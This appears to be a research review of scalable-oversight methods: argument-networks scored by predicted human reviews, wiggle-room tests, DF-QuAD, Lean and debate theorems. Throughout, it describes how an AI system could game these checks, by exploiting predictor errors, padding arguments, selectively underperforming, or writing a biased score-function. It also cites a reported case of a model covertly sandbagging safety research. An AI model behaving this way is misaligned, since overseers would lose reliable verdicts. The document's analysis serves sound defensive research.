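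A twin can do well on these measures by giving the answer most people would give. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, tested the twins from the 500-question survey more strictly. They used 12 experiments in which each person saw one of two versions of a problem, and checked whether the twins could predict who would answer higher or lower than others who saw the same version. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, the median correlation was 0.028 and the highest was 0.26. In one experiment, on how the wording of a choice affects people, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well, but their correlation with individual answers was 0.003.

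Those twins used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model. Wang and colleagues also tried newer models on a study of political attitudes, where knowing a person's party should make prediction easier. The best, GPT-5.4, did slightly better than GPT-4.1-mini, averaging 0.222 compared with 0.190.

Unusual people may be the hardest to predict, and reviewers who are exceptionally hard to fool are unusual. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave language models a person's Facebook posts and asked them to fill in a personality questionnaire as that person. The posts did not consistently help. The models did best on people near the middle of each scale and often gave moderate answers for people at the extremes. However, the models in this test were also old, and personality is not the same as skill at spotting errors.

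The predictions might have to be very precise. In Barstad's example, perhaps fewer than 0.1% of the reviewers who are hardest to fool disagree with a typical node, but 1% disagree with a misleading one. A predictor that always predicted agreement would be right at least 99% of the time on both kinds of node, but would never flag a misleading one. Testing whether a predictor can tell the two apart would take many real reviews, since even 1,000 reviews of a misleading node would produce only about ten objections.

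None of these experiments asked people to check steps in a long argument, and the questions were designed by researchers rather than by an AI system seeking approval. In a network, the AI system has an incentive to look for steps on which the predictor is wrong. Suppose the predictor wrongly predicts human approval for one false step in 1,000. An AI system that tries 10,000 false steps will find about ten that it can use, even though the predictor is highly accurate on average. To discover these errors, people would have to review the steps that the AI system selected, which are the ones Barstad is most reluctant to show them.

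## Scoring an argument-network and testing for contradictory conclusions

A *score-function* is a program that combines predicted reviews of an argument-network, possibly thousands of them, into one number meant to show how far people can trust the network's conclusion. The AI system that writes the network tries to make this number as high as possible, so it may argue for a false conclusion if that conclusion can still get a high score. Barstad lists things a score-function could take into account, but has not written one.

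### What could count towards the score

For each node, the score-function would first use a prediction of whether reviewers would agree, how confident they would be, and how far the prediction itself can be trusted. A strict version could reject any step on which the reviewers' predicted confidence is below some threshold. In *What if Debate and Factored Cognition had a (mutated) baby?*, Barstad suggests that an AI system might still be able to convince people of a contradiction, but might need more steps to do it. The number of steps it needs would then be a rough measure of how much the threshold helped.

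Barstad would also give extra weight to reviewers who are hard to fool. He suggests finding them without an answer key, by looking for people who are hard to convince of contradictory claims. If someone would accept every step of an argument for a claim and every step of an argument against it, they have made a mistake somewhere, even if nobody knows which argument is wrong. The measure is imperfect because a reviewer who rejects almost everything, or who holds firmly to a false belief, is also hard to convince of contradictions.

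A small rise in disagreement among the hard-to-fool reviewers could mark a node as suspicious even if nearly all of them accept it. To test whether this pattern picks out bad steps, Barstad's draft proposes banning every step that shows it and checking whether contradictions become harder to reach.

Other information would come from the content of the nodes, including whether the reviewer has to remember many things at once or picture a shape in three dimensions, and whether people often make a particular mistake on this kind of step. Simple software could measure some properties, such as the length of the text or the number of nested clauses. For others, the score-function would rely on predictions of how reviewers would answer.

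A conclusion is also safer if it rests on a few assumptions and several separate lines of argument than if it comes at the end of a very long chain, where a single bad node can invalidate the whole argument.

### Why multiplying the steps is harsh

The obvious way to combine the nodes is to estimate the chance that each step is sound and multiply these chances. Suppose an argument has 200 steps, each 99.5% likely to be sound, and the errors are independent. The chance that all 200 are sound is 0.995^200, or about 37%. To raise this to 95%, each step would have to be about 99.97% likely to be sound, or one error in roughly 3,900 steps. With 10,000 steps at 99.5% each, the chance would be practically zero.

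The 37% is the probability that every step in the argument is sound, not that the conclusion is true, since an argument with a flawed step can still reach a true conclusion. It also covers only one argument in the network. If two separate arguments of 200 steps each support the same conclusion, the chance that at least one is completely sound is about 60%. If they share their first 100 steps, it is about 51%.

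Assuming independence can make the result too low or too high. Suppose all 200 steps use the same template, and only the template could be wrong. If the template is 99.5% likely to be sound, so is the whole argument. But if two arguments rely on the same faulty survey, assuming independence greatly overstates how much support the second one adds.

Barstad therefore suggests a simulation. The program would first estimate how likely each node is to be wrong and which nodes are likely to be wrong together, for example because they contain almost the same step in different words. It would then run many random trials, each time marking some nodes as wrong and checking whether the others still lead from the assumptions to the conclusion. The share of trials in which they do could serve as the score.

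The difficulty is estimating which nodes are likely to fail together. Even 200 nodes form 19,900 pairs, and a group of three or more nodes may share a weakness that isn't obvious from any pair.

### A scoring rule that exists

Researchers in computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents arguments as formal structures, have rules for scoring a network of arguments. One is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses it to decide whether claims are true. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim, and can then write arguments for and against those. Unlike the nodes in Barstad's networks, these arguments only have to count for or against something, not prove it.

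Each argument gets a starting score between 0 and 1. DF-QuAD then works up from the bottom of the tree and calculates a final *strength* for each argument, and lastly for the claim. It first combines all the supporting arguments into one number, *s*, and all the opposing arguments into another, *a*. For arguments with strengths *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, the combined number is

1 − (1 − *v*₁) × (1 − *v*₂) × … × (1 − *v*ₙ),

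or 0 if there are none. If *b* is the starting score of the claim, its strength is

- *b* + (1 − *b*) × (*s* − *a*) if the support is stronger, and
- *b* − *b* × (*a* − *s*) if the opposition is at least as strong.

Freedman and colleagues use the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument, that the works were controversial, has a strength of 0.85. The opposing argument, that one can't be sure without precise historical records, has a strength of 0.70. If the claim starts at 0.5, its strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. The program calls a claim true if its strength is at least 0.5, so it would accept this one. (Freedman and colleagues give a strength of 0.75 for the example, which corresponds to a starting score of about 0.71.)

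Now suppose someone adds a reply of strength 0.6 to the opposing argument. That argument drops to 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.28, and the claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.785.

The language model sets the starting scores by rating its own arguments, without any training for this task. Freedman and colleagues note that human ratings are expensive and that people would probably disagree a lot about how strong a single argument is. They tested the model's ratings indirectly, by checking whether the final verdicts were right. The verdicts were about as accurate as those from simpler ways of asking the model. The main benefit is that a person can see which arguments led to a verdict, correct a score or add an argument, and see exactly how the verdict changes.

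In *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), three small models wrote the arguments, and a stronger one, GPT-4o mini, rated them for relevance, factual accuracy and ambiguity. It gave each argument one of seven labels, which a fixed table converted to numbers. This method was more accurate than the small models and than asking GPT-4o mini directly.

A network scored this way would be only as reliable as its starting scores, which in Barstad's proposal would come from predicted human reviews. Even with accurate starting scores, the rule can go wrong if an AI system writes arguments to raise the final score. Neither experiment trained a model to do this, and Ng and colleagues left the effect of misleading models to future work, but such a model could learn to add many weak arguments. Ten supporting arguments with a strength of only 0.3 each combine to about 0.97, which would outweigh a single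 objection of 0.9. A claim that started at 0.5 would then end at about 0.54 and count as true.

Repeating an argument can also raise a claim's score. A second copy of the argument that Kepler's works were controversial would raise the score of the claim it supports from 0.575 to about 0.64. In one version of their method, Ng and colleagues merge arguments from different models if software rates them as similar enough in meaning. This would remove many repetitions, but it wouldn't merge 40 studies that discuss different results and all draw on one faulty survey.

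DF-QuAD also lets a claim and its negation both count as true. Suppose the model writes one tree for the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain and another for the claim that they never were. If each claim starts at 0.5, with support of 0.85 and opposition of 0.70, both end at 0.575.

### The wiggle-room test

Barstad uses the term *wiggle-room* for how far a score-function lets contradictory conclusions both score highly. To test for it, we ask an AI system for the best argument-network it can write for a claim, and then for the best one it can write for the claim's negation. If both score highly, a false conclusion has scored highly, and we should distrust the score-function. We can run this test without knowing which conclusion is true. For example, we may not know whether the modelling assumption in the social science project is justified, but we know that it can't be both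 justified and unjustified.

Barstad gives an example in which an AI system has to argue that 97 is not a prime number by listing whole numbers whose product is 97. The list "1, 97" meets this requirement. A second argument could show that 97 is prime, because none of 2, 3, 5 and 7 divides it and any larger factor would have to be paired with a smaller one. If the rules accept both arguments, the contradiction shows that the rules are flawed. In this case, an easy fix is to require at least two numbers on the list, all greater than 1.

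A score-function that gives every network zero has no wiggle-room, but it is useless. Barstad therefore also wants to measure *reach*, the range of questions for which a network can score highly in favour of some answer. Reducing wiggle-room often reduces reach. For example, banning ambiguous terms should reduce wiggle-room, but it would also rule out many subjects. Barstad thinks it possible that only fields like mathematics and computer science will allow low wiggle-room.

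Some contradictions appear only when two networks are combined. Suppose a network about the modelling assumption counts study 37 because its sample was random, while a network on another topic contains the conclusion that the people in that sample were volunteers. To find such conflicts, Barstad would give a finished network to a second AI system, which writes its own network and merges the two at their identical nodes. The second system succeeds if the merged network has high-scoring nodes with contradictory conclusions, and at least one of those nodes comes from the original network. A third system can then try the same with the second system's network.

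If the search finds a contradiction, the score-function is certainly faulty, but finding none may only mean that the AI system searched poorly. The test assumes that the AI system puts equal effort into every request, and Barstad doesn't explain how to ensure this. An AI system trying to convince people of a false claim could write a strong network for the claim and a weak one for its negation. The score-function would then appear to have no wiggle-room on that question. Developers can't assume equal effort, since OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models covertly did worse work on some safety research.

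Competition might help with this. Barstad suggests that AI systems could bet on the scores they could reach, and other systems could bet against them. For example, a system might bet that it has at least a 99.97% chance of writing a network for a given claim that scores 88.2% or more. Barstad proposes this mainly to save computation, since a convincing bet could replace writing the network. But betting would also give a rival a reason to show that a better network for the negation exists. Betting wouldn't help if the rivals all held back on the same questions, as copies of one model might.

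A critic of the proposal objected to demanding consistency, arguing that good arguments often point in different directions and that an AI system should be able to offer arguments both for and against a claim, more like drafts than final products. DF-QuAD is designed to weigh such arguments. Barstad replied that an argument-network can have an uncertain conclusion as long as each step towards it is firm. For example, the conclusion could be that if we accept certain principles for weighing studies, the modelling assumption is probably justified. Reviewers would then judge the principles separately. This approach still requires weighing, but moves it into the assumptions. Barstad doesn't know how many subjects the approach would suit.

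### AI systems that propose score-functions

People have some idea of when arguments mislead them, so they could write the score-function themselves, but a very capable AI system might know far more about this. Barstad compares using such a system to asking one magician to set rules for another. A huge number of tricks rely on far fewer techniques, and a magician would know which techniques a rule such as "no cards" or "use only one hand" makes impossible. Some AI systems would therefore write argument-networks, while others would propose score-functions and earn points if these have low wiggle-room and wide reach.

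Barstad argues that we don't have to trust the AI system that writes a score-function, a program that recognises good arguments, because other AI systems can search the score-function for contradictions. This is a response to the objection that the method seems circular, since if we trusted an AI system to write the program, we could just trust that system's answers.

However, a score-function can easily avoid contradictions by giving high scores only to the conclusions its author prefers. In the extreme case, an AI system could submit a copy of itself as the score-function and approve any conclusion it chose. Barstad proposes several limits to prevent this.

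AI systems would have to write score-functions using a *function-builder*, a tool that can produce only certain kinds of program. A strict builder might let them choose a few numbers in a program that people have already written, such as how much extra weight to give reviewers who are hard to fool. A looser one might let them combine ready-made pieces of code.

The score-function could use predicted answers only to questions on a list people set in advance. Otherwise, an AI system could favour one answer to a famous open problem by including the question "Does this node conclude the opposite?" and subtracting points whenever reviewers would say yes. Barstad also considers letting AI systems add their own questions if reviewers would rank them as no more suspicious or narrowly targeted than those on the list. There could also be a limit on the number of questions, such as 40. An AI system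 that needs most of its 40 questions to catch misleading arguments in general would have few left for favouring one conclusion.

Each part of the score-function would receive as little information as possible. The part that scores a node might receive only the node's template and the predicted answers to questions about the node, but not its text. The part that scores the whole network would receive the connections between nodes and each node's score, but not what any of the nodes are about. Withholding this information makes it hard to favour a particular conclusion, but it also makes it harder to detect that two nodes rely on the same survey, unless one of the permitted questions is about shared sources.

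Finally, the code would have to be short, leaving no room for complicated reasoning or a long list of exceptions. The separate software that predicts reviews would not count towards the length.

Barstad also wants to test whether these limits work, by looking for wiggle-room in the choice of score-function. An AI system would try to build two score-functions that obey the limits and don't contradict themselves, one that lets a network for some claim score highly and another that lets a network for its negation score highly. If it succeeds, the limits leave enough freedom to choose the answer, so we can't trust a score-function just because it obeys them and has no contradictions of its own.

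People may not know how strict the limits should be, such as how short the code must be or how many templates to allow. Barstad would therefore repeat the test with different sets of limits and look for contradictions among all the score-functions that any set permits. Barstad expects stricter limits to make the score-functions agree more, provided the limits work as intended. If score-functions that meet strict limits still support opposite conclusions, the designers have misunderstood what their limits do.

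### Consistent but false

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), John Wentworth argues that people can't safely hand over work they don't understand. The essay starts from a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. A client like this can't tell a real expert from a confident fraud. Wentworth worries most that the client often won't notice that anything has gone wrong, and so can't improve the result by trial and error.

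In the comments, Barstad offered argument-networks as a possible answer. A critic replied that the proposal fails if reviewers lack the knowledge to judge the steps, or don't realise that they lack it. The critic added that a score-function can be free of contradictions and still reward falsehood. Barstad agreed that low wiggle-room is necessary but not sufficient.

For example, suppose 40 of the 99 studies use the same faulty survey, but every reviewer believes the survey was sound. A network that supports the modelling assumption will score highly. An opposing network would need a node stating that the survey was faulty, and the reviewers would reject that node. So the wiggle-room test finds no contradiction, and the false conclusion keeps its high score.

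Barstad replies that it should be harder to build a score-function that is wrong only about selected things than one that is generally reliable, just as it is harder to make a bowl that holds water except on Sunday afternoons than one that always holds it. According to Barstad, a score-function can have low wiggle-room because it picks out the cases in which people judge well, because its code carries out reasoning that leads to particular conclusions, or because its author wrote in a bias. Short code leaves no room for that reasoning. The limits on questions and information make it difficult to write in a bias, and any special exception makes the code longer.

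The score-function would also have to pass tests on a huge number of conclusions that people can check, such as facts they already know, the results of safe experiments, and what a piece of code does when run. To pass, a misleading score-function would have to score all of these correctly and be wrong only on conclusions that people can't check.

The reply is strongest in mathematics and computing, where one false claim quickly leads to others, making contradictions easy to find. If reviewers accepted that 2 + 2 = 5, an AI system could subtract 4 from both sides to get 0 = 1, and then multiply to show that any two numbers are equal. But even in mathematics, consistency doesn't always settle which statement to accept. Under Euclid's parallel postulate, exactly one line through a point not on a given straight line is parallel to that line. Geometers can accept or deny this without contradicting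 themselves, so consistency alone can't determine which kind of geometry describes physical space.

Facts about the world are often less connected to each other than mathematical facts are. For example, whether people answered an old survey honestly may have no consequence that anyone can check today. A false belief about their honesty could therefore survive any number of searches for contradictions.

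The reply also assumes that someone has to add the error to the score-function, but in the survey example nobody does. The reviewers are mistaken, and an accurate predictor reproduces their mistake however short and general the score-function is. A bias could also be hidden in the predictor, since its code doesn't count towards the length limit. Barstad relies on separate tests of the predictors to catch this, and those tests are weakest for the nodes that nobody is willing to show to people.

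An error in a score-function also doesn't have to be a special exception. A score-function might give more weight to steps that fit established opinion. This rule is short, applies to every subject, and would mislead us wherever established opinion is wrong. The wiggle-room test might not reveal the problem, because reviewers who share an opinion will rarely support its opposite too. Comparing the conclusions with known answers could reveal it, as long as established opinion is wrong about something people can check. These comparisons may therefore be a better test of a score-function's reliability than the search for contradictions.

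The critic also asked why limits would help if the people who set them don't really understand what they are doing. Barstad answers that the search one level up should show whether different score-functions converge on the same conclusions. But if they all rely on predictions of the same reviewers, they may converge on the reviewers' mistakes.

Another, more hopeful comment on *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* argues that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, because otherwise someone who solved a hard problem could never convince anybody. This is a good reason to expect reviewers to judge many steps of reasoning well, but it doesn't apply to facts they have no way to learn.

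Barstad's reply makes it plausible that a deliberate bias would be hard to hide in a short, restricted program. It doesn't show that errors the reviewers share would be discovered, and nobody has tested either point in an experiment.

### Proof checkers as trusted scorers

Mathematics already has a scorer that people can trust. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write mathematical statements and proofs. Lean's small core program checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic and accepts the proof only if all the steps are valid, regardless of who wrote it or how persuasive it sounds.

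Errors don't build up as they do with human reviewers, because Lean applies the same rules to every step. A proof with 200,000 steps can therefore be as trustworthy as one with 200. If Lean failed the wiggle-room test by accepting proofs of both a statement and its negation, either the starting assumptions would be contradictory or the checker would be faulty.

AI systems now produce such proofs in large numbers. The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) that about 45% of the papers in a large OpenAI release of AI-written mathematics came with proof code that a computer can check. Readers don't have to follow the argument to know that the statements in this code have been proved.

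People still have to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended. Someone who wants to prove that a majority of the 99 studies support the modelling assumption might use Lean to prove that the number of supporting studies minus the number of other studies is at least zero. With ordinary subtraction this would work, because if only 49 studies supported the assumption, the result would be 49 − 50 = −1 and the statement would be false. But Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, and Lean defines 49 − 50 as 0. The formal statement would therefore be true for any counts, and Lean would correctly accept a proof of it.

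Barstad similarly argues that people need further arguments to connect computer-checked proofs with the claims they are supposed to support. An argument-network could contain both the proofs and these arguments. It could also use programs less directly. For example, instead of proving Pythagoras' theorem step by step, an AI system could write a program that proves theorems, and then argue that people can trust the program.

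Barstad hopes that in some networks more than 99.9% of the steps could be firm, with only a few softer ones connecting them to the real question. Errors would then accumulate much less. If a proof checker handled 195 of the 200 steps in the earlier example, and the other five were each 99.5% likely to be sound, the chance that the whole argument is sound would rise from 37% to about 97.5%. But the remaining steps may well be the hardest to judge. For the modelling assumption, Lean could check the counting and much of the statistics, but people would still have to decide whether the survey behind 40 of the studies was any good.

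## Theorems on what a limited judge can check

Theorists who study debate treat human judgment as something they can consult but not look inside, and ask how few consultations a judge needs to reach the right verdict. They treat it this way because nobody can write out the rules by which people decide, for example, whether a survey was sound. By contrast, the proof checker Lean can check a proof without help because its developers wrote all its rules in code.

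### The human as an oracle

A *human-judgment oracle* is a black box that takes a yes-or-no question and returns a person's answer. The task is a set of instructions that a computer with access to the oracle could follow. For the 99 studies, the instructions might be to ask the oracle ten questions about each study, pass the study if all ten answers are favourable, and check whether at least 50 studies passed.

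*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models the debaters and the judge as algorithms with access to the same oracle for human answers. The judge applies the rules of the debate and consults the oracle by asking real people, while the debaters' access represents their ability to predict how people would answer. Only the judge's questions therefore count as human work, and the debaters can consult the oracle millions of times without adding to it. As in the work of Li and colleagues, the human answer counts as correct even if people would misjudge a survey.

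A theorem *relativizes* if it stays true when all the parties can consult the same black box, whatever the box contains. Some of the best-known theorems about checking don't relativize, including Adi Shamir's 1992 proof that a single untrusted system can convince a fast checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, a very large class that also appears in the theory of debate. The proof turns logic into algebra by writing true as 1 and false as 0, replacing "x and y" with x × y, and replacing "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The checker can then test a formula at random numbers, such as x = 212, which almost always exposes a false claim. This test doesn't work when the black box is a person's judgment. A person can say whether study 37 had a large enough sample, which gives a 0 or a 1, but the algebra also requires their answer to a question in which some part equals 212, which they can't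 give because no such question exists.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that Shamir's theorem becomes false once the task can depend on a black box. Theorists who want to apply such results to human judgment therefore look for ones that relativize, meaning that they still hold when the task depends on a black box. One way to get such results is to add a second AI system that argues against the first.

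### Unlimited debaters and PSPACE

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The time can grow much faster than the memory because a computer can reuse its memory. For example, a counter with 100 binary digits can count to about 10^30, which would take far longer than the age of the universe at a billion steps per second.

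PSPACE includes the problem of deciding whether the first player can force a win in Go when the number of turns is limited. It also includes computing the state of a simulated physical system after an enormous number of steps, if each state has a short description.

To show that debate can settle all such problems, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast program, H. Without help, H has to answer the question *q* itself. If one AI system can propose a solution *x*, H only has to check it, so the problem becomes whether there is an *x* for which H(*q*, *x*) returns yes. If a second system can reply with *y*, the problem becomes whether there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, H(*q*, *x*, *y*) returns yes. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every".

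Every problem in PSPACE can take this form with a moderate number of turns, which is a textbook result. A debate is then a game in which Alice chooses the values after each "there is", Bob chooses the values after each "for every", and H judges the finished game. If the statement is true, Alice can win whatever Bob does, and if it is false, Bob can win whatever Alice does. The Go problem already has this form, and its judge only has to check that the players followed the rules and count the score. The proof doesn't depend on how H works, so it still holds if H consults a human-judgment oracle.

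Alice and Bob may have to do far more work than the judge. Suppose they disagree about a simulation of a trillion steps. The halving method narrows the dispute to one step in 40 rounds, and the judge can check that step. But to truthfully report the simulation's state at the halfway point, Alice has to run half a trillion steps. In other problems, the honest side might have to search every possible game to win. Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem also leaves open whether a lie that is easy to tell could take an impossible amount of work to refute.

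### Cross-examination and doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted a debate that an honest system could win with about as much work as the task itself requires. They use a rule called *cross-examination*. One debater, Alice, follows the instructions and commits to every step in writing, including the answers she expects people to give. The other, Bob, does the same work, compares the results and names one step as wrong. The judge checks only that step, by running a program if it is a calculation or asking a person if it is a human judgment.

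The debaters and the judge can also question separate copies of Alice or Bob that can't communicate with each other. A copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so Alice can't adjust her answers to protect that part. With language models, a developer can get the same effect by deleting the earlier messages before asking the next question.

In the example of the 99 studies, Alice would write 990 answers, 99 verdicts and the count. With the halving method, the judge has to read up to 25 short statements. With cross-examination, Bob points directly to the false answer, and the judge asks a person that one question.

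In the *doubly-efficient debate* of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, both the honest debater and the judge work efficiently. If a task takes *T* steps, an honest debater needs time proportional to *T* log *T*, only a little more than the task itself. The judge needs time proportional to *l* log *T*, where *l* is the length of a question to the oracle, and asks people a fixed number of questions, however large *T* is. An honest Alice always wins if the claim is true, and an honest Bob always wins if it is false, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

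In a variant of the theorem, Alice proposes a plan and a written justification for it, so people don't have to supply the instructions. The guarantee holds as long as a person with enough time could check the whole justification. After training, the debate still runs but no longer involves people, and the developer accepts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

An honest Alice has a hard task under the theorem, because Bob can win by finding any wrong step, even a harmless one. If she predicts each human answer correctly 99.9% of the time, a record with 990 answers would be free of errors only about 37% of the time, so a true claim could often lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debaters could manage with an oracle that is only approximately right.

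A very capable AI system might reach conclusions for which there is no argument of reasonable length that a person could check. Dropping the requirement that such an argument exist would bring back obfuscated arguments, whose flaws an honest debater can't feasibly find.

### When people disagree

This version of the theorem assumes that a question always gets the same answer. In a second version, people may disagree, so each question has some probability of a yes. The debate then works as follows:

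1. At each step that needs a human judgment, Alice states the probability that a person would say yes.
2. Alice and Bob each contribute a random number, and the combination decides whether this step counts as a yes or a no. If Alice stated 75%, it counts as a yes three times in four. Neither side can control the result, because neither sees the other's number in advance.
3. Bob can stop the debate at any step by disputing Alice's probability.
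4. If Bob does so, the judge puts that question to many people. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to her number, and otherwise Bob wins.
5. If Bob never objects, the last step gives the verdict.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob disputes this, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them find the flaw. Alice's probability estimates resemble the predicted reviews in an argument-network, except that an opponent chooses which prediction to test on real people.

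The guarantee is weaker in this version. An honest Alice wins at least 60% of debates about a true claim, and a dishonest one wins at most 40% of debates about a false claim. A developer can reduce the chance of a wrong verdict to about 2% by running the debate 101 times independently and taking a majority vote. Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked a slightly different version of this theorem in Lean.

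The theorem also needs the task to be stable, because many small errors in Alice's probabilities could add up to a wrong verdict. Let O be the real oracle and O′ any other oracle. The task is *K*-Lipschitz if

|P(yes with O) − P(yes with O′)| < *K* × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any one question),

where P is the probability that the whole task ends in a yes. In other words, small changes in how people answer can change the final result by at most *K* times as much.

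*K* can vary widely in the example of the 99 studies. Suppose, for simplicity, that people judge each study with a single question and are certain of their answers. If exactly 50 studies pass and people become 1% less likely to pass each of them, the chance that all 50 still pass falls to about 61%. A change of one percentage point per study therefore changes the result by 39 points, and for very small changes the factor is 50. If 66 studies pass, the same 1% makes almost no difference, and *K* is about 3.

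The number of people the judge has to ask grows with *K*², so the method saves human effort only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*. For the narrow majority, *K*² is 2,500, and asking about all 99 studies would be easier.

A fixed number of questions can still be very large, even when *K* is small. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' published version, the judge collects 192 × *d*² × log 100 answers, where *d* = 150*K*. For *K* = 1, this is about 20 million answers to a single question. Constants in such proofs are usually much larger than necessary, so a practical version would surely need fewer answers. But the theorem shows only that the human effort doesn't grow with the length of the task, which doesn't guarantee that the effort is feasible.

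### Counting the bits a judge reads

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the judge's work more exactly. They define the *debate query complexity* of a problem as the smallest number of bits (single 0s and 1s) that a judge must read from the debate and the original question to be sure of the right verdict when the honest side plays well.

They describe the task as a circuit, a network of simple logical gates that each combine two bits into one. An "and" gate, for example, gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. They prove that the judge never has to read more than

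log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits.

For a circuit with about a million (2^20) gates, the judge needs only 23 bits. Bob uses 20 of them to say which gate is wrong. The other three are the value Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs. If it is an "and" gate with inputs 1 and 0, and Alice wrote 1, Alice loses. Doubling the size of the circuit adds only one bit, so a circuit with about a billion gates would need 33.

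No method can do much better. Each bit the judge reads can affect where they look next, so with *b* bits they can reach fewer than 2^*b* different places. If the answer may depend on any one of a million input bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which requires reading at least 20 bits. Letting the judge choose places at random could reduce that by only about three bits.

The same idea works for every problem that debate can decide with a fast judge. Alice and Bob hold an ordinary debate, and Alice then writes out the judge's calculation as a circuit, so that the judge only has to check one gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that with an input of a million bits, a judge would need to read only around 20 bits, however complex the problem. This seems a little too optimistic, because the number of bits depends on the size of the judge's calculation. If the number of gates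 is the square of the input length, their formula gives 43 bits, which is still very few.

But counting bits leaves out most of what a person does when reading an argument. A person might spend an hour reading study 37 to give a one-bit answer about whether its sample was suitable. Bob's 20 bits identify a place in the argument without explaining what the symbols there mean or which earlier definitions they depend on. Someone may have to read 40 pages of background before the disputed step makes sense. The judge's time in doubly-efficient debate depends on the length of the question, which partly accounts for this reading.

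The result on bits also assumes debaters with unlimited abilities and a circuit that everyone knows in advance, but an argument about the quality of a survey doesn't come as a circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list several open problems, including how to count questions about human values, what happens with less powerful debaters, and whether debates between real language models need so little reading. Holland and colleagues show that a correct verdict doesn't determine what else a debate's transcript conveys to the judge.

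### Spot checks instead of an opponent

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate depends on two evenly matched AI systems with proper incentives to argue against each other, and on at least one of them being truthful. They doubt that developers can count on these conditions.

The objection about matched abilities applies only partly to doubly-efficient debate, which allows the dishonest side unlimited computing power. But the honest side must still be able to do the whole task and predict people's answers. The guarantee against false claims also assumes that Bob looks for the error and reports it. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model, and the model mispredicts how people would judge a certain kind of survey, Bob won't object.

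Whether training produces good debaters is a separate question that the theorems don't address. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists four claims that a developer would have to defend:

- Training has come close to an equilibrium of the debate game, where neither side could do much better by changing its strategy.
- Near such an equilibrium, the AI system makes mistakes in no more than a small share of cases.
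- Continued training keeps the error rate low during use.
- Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable outcomes.

The theorems help mainly with the second claim.

Chen and colleagues therefore ask what a single AI system could prove to a judge without an opponent. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) rules out a general solution. It proves that there can be no short proofs for computations that consult a random black box, even if the checker can ask follow-up questions and the AI system has limited computing power. As with the narrow majority, if any single wrong answer would change the result, a judge with no opponent to point out the error has to check every answer.

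Short proofs become possible if a computation is what Chen and colleagues call *ε-robust*, meaning that its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The AI system carries out the task and records every question it would ask people, along with the answer. It sends the judge a short code computed from this record. In practice, it can't find a different record with the same code, so it can't change the recorded answers later. It then uses cryptography to prove that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result, which requires no human judgment. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, puts those questions to people, and rejects the claim if any of those recorded answers is wrong.

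For ε = 1%, this means 200 questions, whether the record contains 10,000 answers or 10 million. If more than 1% of the recorded answers are wrong, 200 random checks have at most a 13% chance of missing them all. About 460 checks would reduce that chance to 1%. The guarantee holds only against AI systems that can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give versions that hold against unlimited computing power, but these need more communication and, when later questions depend on earlier answers, more human judgments.

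Chen and colleagues argue that tasks involving human judgment should be robust anyway, because people make mistakes and a result that depends on every answer being right isn't worth much. To make a task more robust, a developer could rephrase each question or ask several people and take the majority answer. This should work well against careless mistakes, but not against a mistake that most people share. They haven't yet formalised the idea or tested which real tasks are robust enough.

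In another method from Chen and colleagues, the judge asks the oracle only one question, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial, a formula built from additions and a limited number of multiplications. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at a million points at most. If the judge picks one point at random from 2^128 possibilities, a false polynomial will almost certainly give the wrong value there. A developer can convert a database into this form but can't convert a person, for the same reason that a person couldn't take part in Shamir's proof. Chen and colleagues present the method as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

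Both methods assume that the judge has instructions for the task and lacks only the time to follow them, so they don't apply to tasks that nobody knows how to do.

### Judges who carry out checks incorrectly

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* drops the assumption that the human answer is always right. One AI system defends a claim, and a person carries out a series of checks on it, rejecting the claim as soon as a check fails and accepting it after enough checks have passed. Let *q* be the chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let *c* be the chance that they do carry it out correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person gets wrong, so it passes each check with a probability of at most

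1 − *c* × (1 − *q*).

The chance that a false claim passes all *n* checks is at most this number to the power *n*. If the AI system always gives adequate answers, a true claim passes them all with probability at least *c*^*n*. More checks give better protection against false claims, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true one.

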